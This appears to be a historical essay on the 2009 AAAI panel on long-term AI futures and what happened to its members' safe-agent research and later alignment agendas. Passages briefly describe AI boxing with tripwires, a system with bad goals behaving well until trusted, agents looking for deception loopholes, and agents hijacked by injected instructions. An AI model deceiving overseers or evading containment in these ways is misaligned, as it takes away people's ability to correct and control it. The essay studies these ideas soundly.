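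All the listed speakers and moderators at the 2009 briefing had been panel members. Four years later, at IJCAI in Beijing, a researcher from one of the few institutes devoted to long-term risk shared the stage with a former AAAI president. The hall was full, although it was a Friday afternoon and no contributed talks remained that day. Bryson concluded that people at IJCAI really cared about the subject, and the turnout supports this to some extent, since people who didn't care were free to skip the session. Her account mentions neither the panel nor any research on safe agents, but she wrote it because she was already forgetting the details, so it may be incomplete.

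### Horvitz's hundred-year study

By early 2014, Horvitz had decided that many of the panel's topics were too hard to address in a single setting. He proposed a programme lasting a century, and Stanford accepted it that June as the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. Under the plan in his memo, a standing committee with rotating members recruits a study panel every five years, and the study panel spends about a year assessing AI and its effects before publishing a report. The committee's main job is to make sure that a report appears, whereas the earlier panel had depended on its two co-chairs to finish one.

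The memo suggests 18 topics, from privacy to the philosophy of mind. "Safety and autonomy", which includes the panel's review of modern versions of Asimov's laws, comes directly before "Loss of control of AI systems". Horvitz, who convened the panel, also connected the two, writing that advances in safe behaviour "would have implications for concerns about the possibility of the loss of control". He therefore saw that safe-agent research might help with the problem that most worried outsiders, although his memo names none of the papers.

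Some of the panel's reassuring tone also survived. Horvitz expected that delays in bringing useful AI into hospitals, schools and transport would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised. He treated loss of control as a technical problem, but also as a question for psychologists, who might find out why people fear superintelligent machines, and for public communication, because premature anxiety might slow or stop valuable research.

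Sheila McIlraith, who attended the panel's 2009 meeting at Asilomar, chairs AI100's standing committee, according to AI100. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) credits AI100 as the origin of the AI Index, a regular collection of data on the field.

The study's reports discuss at length the problems that Tambe's group on the panel had emphasised. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI's promises and perils*, an undated article that appears to describe the 2021 report, summarises the report's message as the need to pay attention to everyday applications of AI and to the ways people abuse it.

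The third report, published in 2026, is less reassuring about the future. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists 12 main findings, including that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". In 2009 the panel's co-chairs had traced much of the public's fear of AI to novels and films. The AI100 study panel also found that even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace continues. This undercuts the argument from slow progress, on which the 2009 panelists had partly relied.

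The finding about science fiction does not specify which risks are emerging, and none of the 12 findings mentions loss of control by name. The closest, on cybersecurity, distinguishes people who abuse AI from powerful AI systems that might themselves cause harm. The panel's short-term group had little need for that distinction in 2009, when it was worried about criminals. None of the findings in Smith recommends a technical method for keeping agents safe. AI100 still asks broad questions about the future, as the panel did, but these findings would not lead anyone to the older research.

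AAAI used the format again for its 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research, which its website lists next to the 2008–2009 panel.

### Research priorities for a sceptical field

The most direct successor to the panel's interim report was *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, none of whom had been on the panel, called their paper a "natural continuation" of the panel and similar projects. Daniel Dewey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark, a physicist, was president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supports research on beneficial AI. They drafted the paper with help from people at a 2015 conference on the future of AI. AAAI's *AI Magazine* first printed it that year, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting its priorities.

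Russell and colleagues cited the panel three times. They listed it among efforts that had widened AI research beyond techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose", and cited it as an example of computer scientists examining their professional duties. They also quoted the interim report at length near the end of a section on how people might keep control of very capable machines.

Russell and colleagues quote the panelists' "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and, after an ellipsis, their shared sense that more research would be valuable. The ellipsis removes their scepticism about a "coming singularity" and about large-scale loss of control. The quotation also omits their advice to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. Someone reading about control would therefore not learn that the panelists had doubted large-scale loss of control too. The new agenda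 thus cited the panel mainly as an authority for doing more research, without the reassurance that had accompanied this recommendation in 2009.

Russell and colleagues also made their own case for the research, arguing that a "non-negligible" chance of AI surpassing people at most mental tasks is enough to justify some research now, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. To warn against confidently dismissing that chance, they recalled that Ernest Rutherford had called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

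The insurance argument needs one more step. Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, and r the fraction of the risk that a research programme would remove. Spending an amount c on the research is worthwhile, if we consider only this benefit, when

p × r × L > c.

An insurer promises to pay if the house burns down, but research might achieve nothing, in which case r is zero and even a large p would not justify the cost. The case for early research also depends on whether there is useful work to do before the dangerous machines exist, and most of the paper lists such work. Still, this argument had an advantage over a debate about dates, because a panelist who considered an intelligence explosion very unlikely could support the research without changing that estimate.

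The acknowledgements are the best evidence in these documents of contact between the two communities. Russell and colleagues thanked four members of the panel for feedback: Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and David Parkes. In the same list they thanked Muehlhauser of MIRI and Hibbard, who had criticised the panel in print. Members of the panel and people who had questioned it had now helped with the same research agenda, though giving feedback does not imply agreement. None of the four panelists had written any of the safe-agent papers.

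### Where the older papers appear, and where they don't

Russell and colleagues divided the computer science of robust AI into verification, validity, security and control. Verification asks whether the designers built the system right, and validity asks whether they built the right system. They described the general form of a verified result as

if the environment satisfies φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies ψ.

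Such an agent can still do harm if the assumption φ is false or ψ is the wrong requirement. They illustrated the second case with a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its dirt container onto the floor, it will keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

The safe-agent papers fit this scheme well. An omission from Friday's model of the office would make φ false, and a lander that never transmits shows that ψ can be too weak. Weld and Etzioni had asked whether their constraints represented harm properly. Russell and colleagues explained that no proof can settle such a question, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to compare the requirement with. But they made this point without mentioning any of the three papers.

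Russell and colleagues cite Weld and Etzioni only once, at the beginning of the discussion of robust AI, for their warning that society would reject unsafe agents. They use the warning to show that safety matters to the field's success, a point that does not depend on Weld and Etzioni's technical work.

Spears's work fared better. Russell and colleagues cited her 2006 chapter on adaptive agents, together with a paper by David Andre and Russell, as sources for "partial programs", in which a designer fixes part of an agent's structure and leaves the rest to learning. The citation is technical because it directs readers to a way of constraining a learning agent. But it does not cover the most distinctive part of her research, her results on which learned changes need a new check.

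That part would have been relevant a few pages later, where Russell and colleagues discussed how to verify systems that modify themselves, "possibly many times in succession". They cited Good and Vinge for the idea of such systems, and MIRI for the logical difficulties. Spears's results apply to repeated changes, because if each change preserves a property, the whole series does. The results did not cover changes to the learning program itself, but a reader new to the subject would have learned that someone had already proved something about repeated self-modification.

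Russell and colleagues do not mention Tambe's group, although they recommend research on one of its main subjects. They call for better ways to transfer control between automated vehicles and drivers, and for more study of how teams of people and computers should divide tasks. They cite other researchers on human control of such systems, and neither Tambe nor Grosz appears among the paper's 85 references.

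Russell and colleagues proposed research on "domestic" goals, which limit how far an agent's effects extend, and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the idea. Their discussion of these goals does not mention Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb and restore constraints, which were earlier attempts to limit an agent's effects.

### Questions for grant applicants

The Future of Life Institute also produced a much longer list, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which reuses large parts of the priorities paper. The survey addresses "potential grantees", so applicants looking for a fundable project might be more likely to follow up a reference here than one in an ordinary bibliography.

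The survey repeats the priorities paper's citations of Weld and Etzioni, Spears, and the panel almost word for word, so they are not independent evidence that anyone else had read the older work. The survey adds one panelist, Alan Mackworth, and cites his research on constraints as a possible way to represent ethical rules in a machine.

Its contributors also asked whether ethics should be a constraint on what an agent does, one of its subgoals, or the main content of its goal. This question is central to the difference between the safe-agent work and alignment research. They thought a constraint would suit a self-driving car but might not be robust enough for a much more powerful system. They also thought that making ethics part of the goal might expose mistakes in people's ethical models sooner and so help to correct them. This is a reason to look beyond constraints, although it assumes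 that people would survive the mistakes and could still correct them. The passage does not cite Weld and Etzioni, even though they had given the constraint option a precise form 20 years earlier.

Much of the new material in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* concerns systems that might work against their operators. The survey suggests building secure software "boxes" for AI, with tripwires that respond to unexpected use of memory or communication channels. It also suggests repeating an experiment in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to let it out. It calls for ways to read a system's goals from the outside, because a system with bad goals might behave well in its box until people trusted it. Weld and Etzioni's softbot could not deceive anyone, so researchers worried about deception had less reason to start from the 1994 paper.

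The survey includes a historical question about early AI scientists: if they had talked a lot about safety, "why was there so little published on the subject?" The 2008–2009 panel would have made a good later case study. The survey's long list of acknowledgments includes Yudkowsky and Vassar, who had both taken part in the 2009 forum debate about experts, but none of the panel's 25 members.

### MIRI's four tests

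MIRI's agenda draws less on the panel than either of these documents does. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) did not cite the panel, Spears or Tambe in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They chose problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few people were already working on, whose answers would help with alignment in particular and not just with building smarter machines, and that would be unsafe to leave to AI systems.

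Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification "absolutely crucial" for very reliable software, but it failed the second test because they saw a "vibrant community" already working on it, and MIRI preferred to leave it to specialists. The test was rather coarse, since much of that community worked on ordinary programs, which do not rewrite their own plans after deployment. Spears's remark about low-hanging fruit suggests that few researchers were working on safe adaptation yet.

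Soares and Fallenstein also had a technical reason to think that existing methods would fall short. They accepted that modern verification might ensure that a "smart" military drone follows its rules of engagement. They contrasted the drone with an AI general commanding a whole war, which would have much more freedom and could devise strategies its designers had never imagined. If such a machine designed an even more intelligent successor, it could not predict everything the successor would do, so it would have to trust the successor's reasoning in general.

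Formal logic makes this kind of trust surprisingly difficult. Suppose that an agent proves its conclusions in a consistent logical theory T, strong enough to express arithmetic, and that its successor will use T as well. The first agent would like to establish, for every statement φ, that

if T proves φ, then φ is true.

Löb's theorem shows that T can prove this sentence only for those φ that T can already prove. If T could prove it for every φ, T would prove every statement, including false ones. Soares and Fallenstein called this the Löbian obstacle and considered it a good starting problem, although they expected practical machines to reason mostly with probabilities. Gordon's method did not face this obstacle, because her model checker searched the finite set of states that a plan could reach and did not rely on another reasoner's proofs. MIRI's problem arose when the agent itself had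 to judge a successor too complex to search this way.

Soares and Fallenstein were also pessimistic about simply forbidding bad behaviour. An agent penalised for deception might look for misleading actions that the technical definition of deception did not cover. They wanted agents with no incentive to deceive people, and called such agents corrigible if they also accepted correction. But they acknowledged that a more intuitive list of alignment problems might put more emphasis on constraining AI or teaching it values.

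Soares and Fallenstein mentioned Weld and Etzioni only at the end, where they quoted the same warning about society rejecting unsafe agents. They said they were worried about "the opposite problem", that society might fail to reject them, and issued their own "call to arms", borrowing the 1994 paper's subtitle. The reversal is a good one, since Weld and Etzioni had assumed that people would recognise an unsafe agent and refuse to use it. But Soares and Fallenstein responded to the older paper as a slogan and didn't take up its technical content.

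| Agenda | The panel | Weld and Etzioni | Gordon/Spears | Tambe's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein | Not cited | Cited once, for a warning that the agenda reverses | Not cited | Not cited |
| Russell and colleagues | Cited in three places, including a long quotation | Cited once, to show why safety matters | Cited once, for partial programs | Not cited |
| *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* | Same three citations | Same citation | Same citation | Not cited |

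The citations of Spears are the only ones in the table that point to a technical method, while the rest are background. None of the three agendas applies her method.

### A panelist's method that did get through

All three agendas do cite a technical paper by a panel member, but it was not about Asimov's laws. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer provides a reward and the agent learns behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. The inverse problem starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In its simplest form, the task is to find a reward R such that the observed behaviour π earns at least as much as any alternative behaviour π′:

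V(π, R) ≥ V(π′, R) for every π′,

where V is the expected total reward. This condition alone is far too weak. If R is zero everywhere, all behaviour earns the same, and the condition holds whatever the person does. Researchers therefore need further assumptions to choose among the rewards that fit.

Inverse reinforcement learning appeals to alignment researchers because an agent would try to work out people's preferences by watching them, so nobody would have to write down everything people care about. Weld and Etzioni had tried to avoid that task by stating a few things an agent must not disturb. Russell and colleagues thought inverse reinforcement learning "may offer a viable approach" to giving machines suitable values. Soares and Fallenstein called such techniques a good start, but they wanted a model of the human operator that could become much more accurate while still representing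 what the operator wanted.

Russell's career probably explains part of this pattern. He had written the inverse reinforcement learning paper, with Ng, and the partial-programs paper that appears beside Spears's chapter, and he was the first author of the 2015 priorities paper. He had therefore already worked on two of the technical ideas about learning agents that entered that agenda. Nobody who had written one of the older papers on Asimov's laws co-wrote any of the three agendas.

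## What did the panelists who knew the safe-agent work do afterwards?

After 2009, none of the four panelists who had written about harm-avoiding agents made the control of advanced AI their main subject. Oren Etzioni ran a research institute and argued in public that people were afraid of the wrong things. Diana Spears worked on swarms of robots, Milind Tambe on security patrols and public health, and Barbara Grosz on teams of people and machines. Most of the work that followed from their safe-agent papers was in aerospace engineering. Bart Selman, Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, who had written none of those papers, did more to address long-term risk.

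### Etzioni answers Musk and Hawking

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen appointed Etzioni founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. In December 2014 Etzioni replied to Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about the dangers of AI. UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a post by his department at the University of Washington, quotes his main objection, that the popular dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". Etzioni thought an AI system would no more start acting for its own purposes than a calculator would start making its own calculations. He added that the software of the day couldn't even pass a fourth-grade science test.

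His institute demonstrated this weakness publicly. According to Inverse, its own program failed an eighth-grade science exam, so the institute offered $50,000 for a program that could pass. Some 8,000 teams competed, and none scored above 60%, although they had to answer only the multiple-choice questions.

The calculator comparison is a fair answer to the fear that machines will develop wishes of their own. It doesn't address the danger described in Etzioni's own 1994 paper, in which a softbot with no wishes deletes irreplaceable files because a user asked for disk space. Omohundro's argument also starts with a goal that a person supplied. Etzioni was right that intelligence and autonomy are separate, since a program that only answers questions can't delete anything. But people decide how much autonomy a program gets, and the more capable it is, the more tasks are worth giving it. Citing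 the exam results repeated the argument from slow progress, and AI has long been able to pass school science tests.

### One question for 193 fellows

Etzioni then polled other experts through AAAI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent an anonymous poll in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, researchers with a long record of contributions to the field. The only question was when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, which the poll defined in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty fellows (41%) answered.

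| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. The article's subtitle said that few of the people who should know "believe AI is a threat to humanity". In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had asked about dates, not about a threat to humanity, and had then treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll himself, so Etzioni had used his answer as evidence that he wasn't worried.

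This objection is correct because the danger from superintelligence depends on both whether it arrives and what happens if it does, and the poll asked only whether it would arrive. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that, by the same reasoning, we should ignore climate change. They also noted that Bostrom had asked about the consequences, which Etzioni left out. In Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

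Dafoe and Russell held that the two surveys did not even conflict on dates. Slate Star Codex's figures for Bostrom's research support them. On average, respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, 24 years after Etzioni's poll, and superintelligence would presumably take longer. But Dafoe and Russell slightly overstated the results themselves when they suggested the alternative headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is "inevitable". The fellows in that 75% had only said they expected it, and 113 others had not replied.

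In November Etzioni responded that all three wanted to assess the risk with data and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He did not explain how a question about timing could measure concern about danger. He wrote that "time will tell" on their remaining differences.

None of the fellows expected superintelligence by March 2026, and they were right. Their longer-term forecasts look less secure. If AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, as the AI Futures Project thinks it may, 74 of the 80 will have been too sceptical.

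Etzioni later suggested watching for "canaries", achievements that would warn us that human-level AI was getting close. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that this works only if the warning leaves ample time to act. A miner can leave the mine in a minute, but if making powerful AI safe takes 20 years of research and the warning comes five years ahead, the research has to start before the warning.

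### New laws, and another softbot

In 2017 Etzioni returned to Asimov, proposing three new rules for AI in the New York Times. Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI* (2017) reproduces them. Under these rules, an AI system must be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator, must disclose that it is not human, and must not keep or reveal confidential information without explicit approval from the source. Etzioni meant the rules to start a discussion that might lead to a United Nations handbook.

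The rule on confidential information resembles the 1994 constraint that protected Gore's private files. But Weld and Etzioni had asked how a program could work out, before it acted, whether an action would do harm. The 2017 rules leave that to the operator, who has a reason to work it out because they will be legally responsible. The first rule also avoids the problem of defining harm, because legislatures and courts have already defined much of what counts as harm. However, a softbot has to decide before it deletes a file, and courts usually decide such questions after the damage is done.

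By 2026 Etzioni was a professor emeritus, according to the Allen School's *Oren Etzioni, Professor Emeritus*, and was working on softbots again. He had co-founded Vercept, whose agent looks at a user's screen, finds the buttons and carries out tasks directly. GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom* describes an interview at an industry event in which he complained that an agent could save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. "We haven't achieved artificial reliability," he said. He called agents power tools, "but still tools working on our behalf", and rejected the idea that they were a new digital species.

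His strongest warnings were about people misusing AI. He had spent more than a year running TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that helped newsrooms and fact-checkers detect faked media before the 2024 elections. He now feared that thousands of agents might flood local and national elections with coordinated fakes. He also called Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a "security nightmare". The agents ran on people's own computers, had access to private information and read strangers' posts, which can contain instructions that hijack an agent. Tambe's focus group on the panel had similar worries in 2009.

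Etzioni's views on long-term risk changed less. *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark* (Etzioni, 2026) describes a debate that October between Etzioni and Tegmark, who wrote the 2015 priorities paper with two others. They disagreed about whether the OpenAI agents' break-in that summer was rogue AI or human error. Etzioni presumably blamed human error, as someone who regards agents as tools would. But the 1994 softbot shows that both descriptions can be true, since a person gives an incomplete order and the program then finds a harmful way to carry it out.

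The two men agreed that companies would not regulate themselves adequately and that AI systems should get only the access they need. Limiting access is blunter than a dont-disturb constraint. Denying a softbot permission to delete files keeps it from losing any, but also prevents it from freeing space by deleting an old file after copying it to tape.

The label "doomer" was fairly new for Tegmark, at least when he appeared with Etzioni. KUOW's *Terrified of a future where machines rule*, a report on an earlier radio conversation between the two, had introduced both as experts with "a more optimistic view" than Musk's.

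### Weld's household robot

Daniel Weld, who wrote the 1994 paper with Etzioni but was not on the panel, stayed closer to the paper's subject in public. Cornell University's *Be Careful What You Tell Your Robot to Do, Expert Warns* (2017) describes his guest lecture on "Computational Ethics for AI". "AIs won't wake up and want to kill us," he told the audience, "but they might hurt us by accident." His examples have the same structure as the pothole and the full disk. A robot told to clean up as much dirt as possible may make messes so that it has more to clean, and one told to do whatever is necessary to keep the house tidy may lock out the cat or the owner.

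Weld advised care in writing the utility function. He and Etzioni had not used one in 1994 because of the search it would require, but by 2017 many systems did search for the best result, so a badly chosen aim mattered more. He also cited Asimov's First Law and asked how a cooking robot would know that peanuts could kill the person it was cooking for. "Brains don't kill," he said, and he thought the danger lay in "effectors", the devices a system can operate, such as a power grid. Etzioni's advice to limit access follows from this.

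Much of this could have come from an alignment researcher, and Russell and colleagues had used almost the same example of a cleaning robot. But Weld's remedy was to make computers "smarter still" and give them common sense. That would help the cook, which lacks a fact about peanuts. It would do less for the cleaning robot, which could understand that its owner hates the mess and still make it, because its utility function rewards only the dirt it collects. Omohundro's paper had been about this second kind of failure, in which greater intelligence makes a machine better at pursuing the wrong goal.

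Weld and Etzioni were still writing together in 2026. *The colorful and cranky language of the AI era* (Etzioni and Weld, 2026) defined more than 35 phrases, including "P(doom)", the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe. Weld and Etzioni also coined a few, such as "agentsomnia".

### Spears's swarms

Spears had left university work by 2014. Muehlhauser introduced her as the owner of Swarmotics, a research company, and a former associate professor at the University of Wyoming. She and her colleagues had been working on swarms of small robots since about 1998, so this research overlapped in time with her papers on Asimovian agents. She controlled the robots with rules borrowed from physics. If something disturbs a formation, each robot responds to the others as a particle responds to forces, and the robots return to formation with very little movement. Her group tested this in simulation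 and on real robots, for tasks such as surveillance and tracing a chemical to its source.

Such a repair is good enough locally but may not be the best for the whole swarm, and nobody proves in advance exactly what every robot will do. Spears accepted this for many tasks but wanted precise guarantees for others, such as controlling an aircraft wing to prevent a stall. Her preferred design placed a monitor above a physics-based controller to enforce strict limits where they were needed.

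In the same interview, she called for regulation, arguing that autonomy was already outpacing safety. Her view came from watching companies release unfinished software and rely on the public to find the faults, which she thought unacceptable for machines that could hurt someone. Besides government rules, she proposed a certificate for safe and secure autonomous products, like the UL mark on electrical goods, so that customers could choose products that had passed the tests. She did not think anyone could guarantee complete safety.

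### Where the safe-agent work went

A talk that Spears gave at NASA's Ames Research Center around 2000 influenced later research more than her seat on the panel did. Researchers at Ames soon followed it up, but they checked different properties and checked them at a different time. Spears had proved statements in temporal logic about a plan before an agent used it. The Ames group mostly used monitors that compare a running system's inputs and outputs with a reference model of how it should respond. The group also preferred properties from control engineering, such as stability, which means roughly that a disturbed system returns to normal instead of swinging further away.

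Spears also mentioned a 2002 paper by Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto, who applied stability to agents that learn by reward. Their approach relies on a Lyapunov function, which gives each state s a number L(s) that is never negative and that works like the energy in a swinging pendulum. Suppose that, outside some target region, the designer allows only actions that lead to a next state s′ with

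L(s′) ≤ L(s) − δ,

where δ is a fixed positive amount. Starting from a state s₀, the agent must then reach the target within L(s₀)/δ steps, because L can't fall below zero. The agent can learn which of the allowed actions is quickest or cheapest, and the guarantee holds whatever it learns. Gordon's safe learning operators had a similar advantage. Here, though, someone has to find a suitable function L and know enough about the system to tell which actions reduce it.

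The research at Ames contributed to the Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control project, which was meant to keep damaged or otherwise troubled aircraft flying safely. Soon after Spears's talk, John Rushby started a second line of work at SRI International, a research institute in California. Like hers, it began with model checking. By 2009 Rushby was proposing a safety case for adaptive systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Rushby's argument led to a monitor that would check the system's performance in use. His colleague Ashish Tiwari worked on verifying adaptive neural networks for the same aircraft project.

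Between 2006 and 2008 Spears joined a DARPA programme on keeping aircraft apart. Two of her graduate students, Antons Rebguns and Derek Green, worked with Geoffrey Levine and Ugur Kuter on planners that operate under safety constraints, and the group published a paper in 2012. Weld and Etzioni had written their planner's constraints by hand, whereas the 2012 paper was, according to its title, about "learning and verifying" constraints. The work combined the older idea of an explicit limit with the later hope, common in alignment research, that a machine could learn what people want it to avoid.

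People therefore continued safe-agent research, with funding and their own workshops. They worked in aviation, where a crash is an obvious disaster and engineers must show that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers.

### Tambe and the attacker who watches

The third line of work that Spears named was Tambe's, at the University of Southern California. Nathan Schurr, first author on the 2006 paper on Asimovian teams, completed a doctorate on teams of humans and agents in 2007. Tambe's main research had moved elsewhere by 2014, but according to Spears he was still discussing the older work in a popular course on AI and science fiction.

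Tambe's group had moved to security games, which model a defender with too few guards to protect every target and an attacker who can watch the guards before choosing one. In 2007, the year before Horvitz convened the panel, the group's system began scheduling checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. The group later developed similar schedules for air marshals, the US Coast Guard and rangers who protect wildlife from poachers.

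A small example shows the idea. An airport has two terminals and one patrol. A successful attack is worth 4 to the attacker at terminal A and 1 at terminal B, and an attack on a guarded terminal is worth nothing. If the patrol guards A with probability c and B the rest of the time, the attacker can expect

4(1 − c) at terminal A, or c at terminal B.

If the defender always guarded A, the attacker could gain 1 for certain at B. The defender does best by making the attacker's expected gains at A and B equal, which happens when c = 4/5. The attacker then expects only 0.8 at either terminal, even after studying the patrols for months. However, the defender must choose each day's post at random, because the attacker could exploit any pattern.

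Tambe's office agents could themselves do harm, so the rules applied to them. In a security game, the harm comes from a hostile person, and the program advises the guards. That threat is much closer to the malicious use that Tambe's focus group discussed in 2009 than to a machine that escapes control.

Tambe applied similar methods to public health, under the name AI for social good. In Los Angeles, his group used AI to choose which homeless young people should pass on information about HIV prevention to their friends. After moving to Harvard in 2019, he worked with an Indian non-profit on deciding which mothers its health workers should call, because they could not call everyone. Both projects were designed to get the most benefit from a few people's time. The main ethical question they raise is whom to help first, which a constraint that forbids harm does little to answer.

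### Grosz's mixed groups

Of the four, Grosz changed direction least. She had worked on collaboration before the panel and continued afterwards. She also chaired the first standing committee of Horvitz's Stanford study. In *Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), Gal and Grosz reviewed research on groups that include people and computer agents. They thought the central question for AI had changed from whether machines could behave intelligently to how to build systems that "function effectively and safely" for people and their societies. Designers have to plan for collaboration from the start, because earlier research had shown that they could not add it later.

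The agents in this research often lack information about the people they work with. For example, a driver-assistance system detects heavy traffic on one route home but doesn't know whether the driver plans to take that route and stop at a pharmacy, so a warning may be useful or just distracting. The agent in the 2006 paper had a similar problem because it didn't know whether a fire chief's order would put people in danger. The stakes are lower in the driving example, where an unnecessary alert only annoys the driver.

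Gal and Grosz, working with Ece Kamar, made such decisions easier to compute when an agent can ignore most of what its partner does and consider only the partner's actions that affect its own. For larger teams, Ofra Amir and colleagues estimated whose work affects whose and used the estimates to choose what to tell each person. In a laboratory study, people who received information chosen this way got more done and felt less overloaded than people using standard methods.

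Gal and Grosz also discussed ethics, and wanted designers to involve the full range of people who would have to work with an agent. They assumed that communities, governments or similar bodies would decide which values the agents should follow. Alignment researchers usually cannot assume this much, because part of their problem is getting a machine to represent people's values at all. Grosz also helped found Embedded EthiCS at Harvard, in which philosophers teach ethics within ordinary computer science courses, so that students consider ethical questions while learning to build systems.

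Gal and Grosz's review also describes a method by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in which a person teaches a learning agent by giving it positive or negative signals. Stone had been on the panel. The method is connected to alignment because it resembles the training from human feedback for which Paul Christiano later became known, but Gal and Grosz discuss it as a way to help agents learn faster.

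### The panelists who took up the long-term question

Dietterich was president of AAAI and Horvitz a former president when alarm about AI reached the newspapers. In January 2015, they wrote in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that AI doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction". They added that researchers still had a great deal of work to do on the risks of relying on AI. The article was similar to the panel's interim report in tone and content.

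Their article *Rise of Concerns about AI* followed in October. According to WinBuzzer, the article identified five classes of risk: bugs, cybersecurity, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", shared autonomy and socioeconomic impacts. Three of these match problems that the safe-agent papers had tackled. The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" refers to the story of an apprentice who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop, which is a fair description of the 1994 softbot. Shared autonomy, in which people and machines hand control back and forth, had been Tambe's and Grosz's subject, and formal verification is one way to find bugs.

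The October article also took a firmer line on loss of control. Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns* quotes its statement that computer scientists "must continue to investigate" the possibility "via any pathway", even if they judge the risks to be "very small and far in the future". In 2009, the panel had recommended telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. Dietterich and Horvitz had not become alarmed since then, but they now argued for doing the research even if the risks were small.

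In the video that accompanied *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich illustrated the research he had in mind with a system that recommends medical treatments, which must be ready for a patient with a disease nobody has seen before. He called robustness to such "unknown unknowns" the big challenge. Gordon had made her agents learn for a similar reason. Dietterich also asked whether a very small part of the population might end up controlling AI and taking all the profit, which had been Hibbard's complaint against the panel.

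Horvitz returned to the subject in *AI, People, and Society*, an editorial for the journal *Science*. He included superintelligence and loss of control among the things that "some fear", and emphasised that AI scientists "remain mystified" by many abilities of the human mind.

David McAllester, who chaired the panel's control group, went further than either of them on his own blog. He thought it "prudent to consider the issue of friendly AI", using Yudkowsky's term, because nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. Slate Star Codex quotes his view that the first general AI systems would be safe because they would not be very intelligent, and that they would make an excellent test bed. He wanted to test ideas such as a "servant mission", in which an AI's purpose is to carry out a person's requests within the law. This plan works only if AI is, for a time, general enough to be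 informative but too weak to be dangerous, and if the lessons from that time still apply to stronger systems.

Selman described the clearest change of mind. In slides for the Future of Life Institute, he recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action". He attributed the change of view over the next five years mainly to machine perception. For decades, researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that someone would supply a description of the world. Even Stanley, the robot car with which Sebastian Thrun's team won a desert race in 2005, had driven "blind" in Selman's view. Once perception worked, all those older methods could be used in real surroundings, including Weld and Etzioni's planner, which needed a complete and correct description before it could start.

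Selman saw no agreement among researchers about what to do, but thought safeguards that keep a system's behaviour within acceptable boundaries were a promising direction. These could be "provable constraints" or separate AI modules that monitor the system while it runs. He noted that it would be hard to characterise new or unpredictable environments well enough for a proof. Weld and Etzioni had worked on the constraints, Spears on the proofs, and the engineers who followed her on the monitors. In his slides, Selman credited Russell with the idea of making AI friendly by design, and mentioned Etzioni as the source of a common-sense puzzle about what a pronoun refers to.

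## Why did they not carry that work into alignment research?

Nobody appears to have asked Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Diana Spears or Milind Tambe why they did not take their safe-agent work into alignment research, so any answer must be inferred from what they wrote, what they did next and how similar researchers behaved. GiveWell once came close to asking. Its *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* explains that staff first tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with arguments about AI risk. They paused that work when they heard about a conference on the subject, attended it, and then moved on to newer material such as the 2015 open letter.

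The evidence suggests they had different reasons. Etzioni doubted the danger, while Tambe and Spears already had sponsors who wanted them to work on other problems. The habits of early alignment researchers do more to explain why nobody else picked up the papers.

We should also ask how surprising the pattern is. Four of the 25 panelists, Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and McAllester, later argued in public that researchers should study long-term risks, and none of them had written a safe-agent paper. If we drew four names at random from the panel, the chance of missing all four of these people would be

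(21 × 20 × 19 × 18) / (25 × 24 × 23 × 22) ≈ 0.47.

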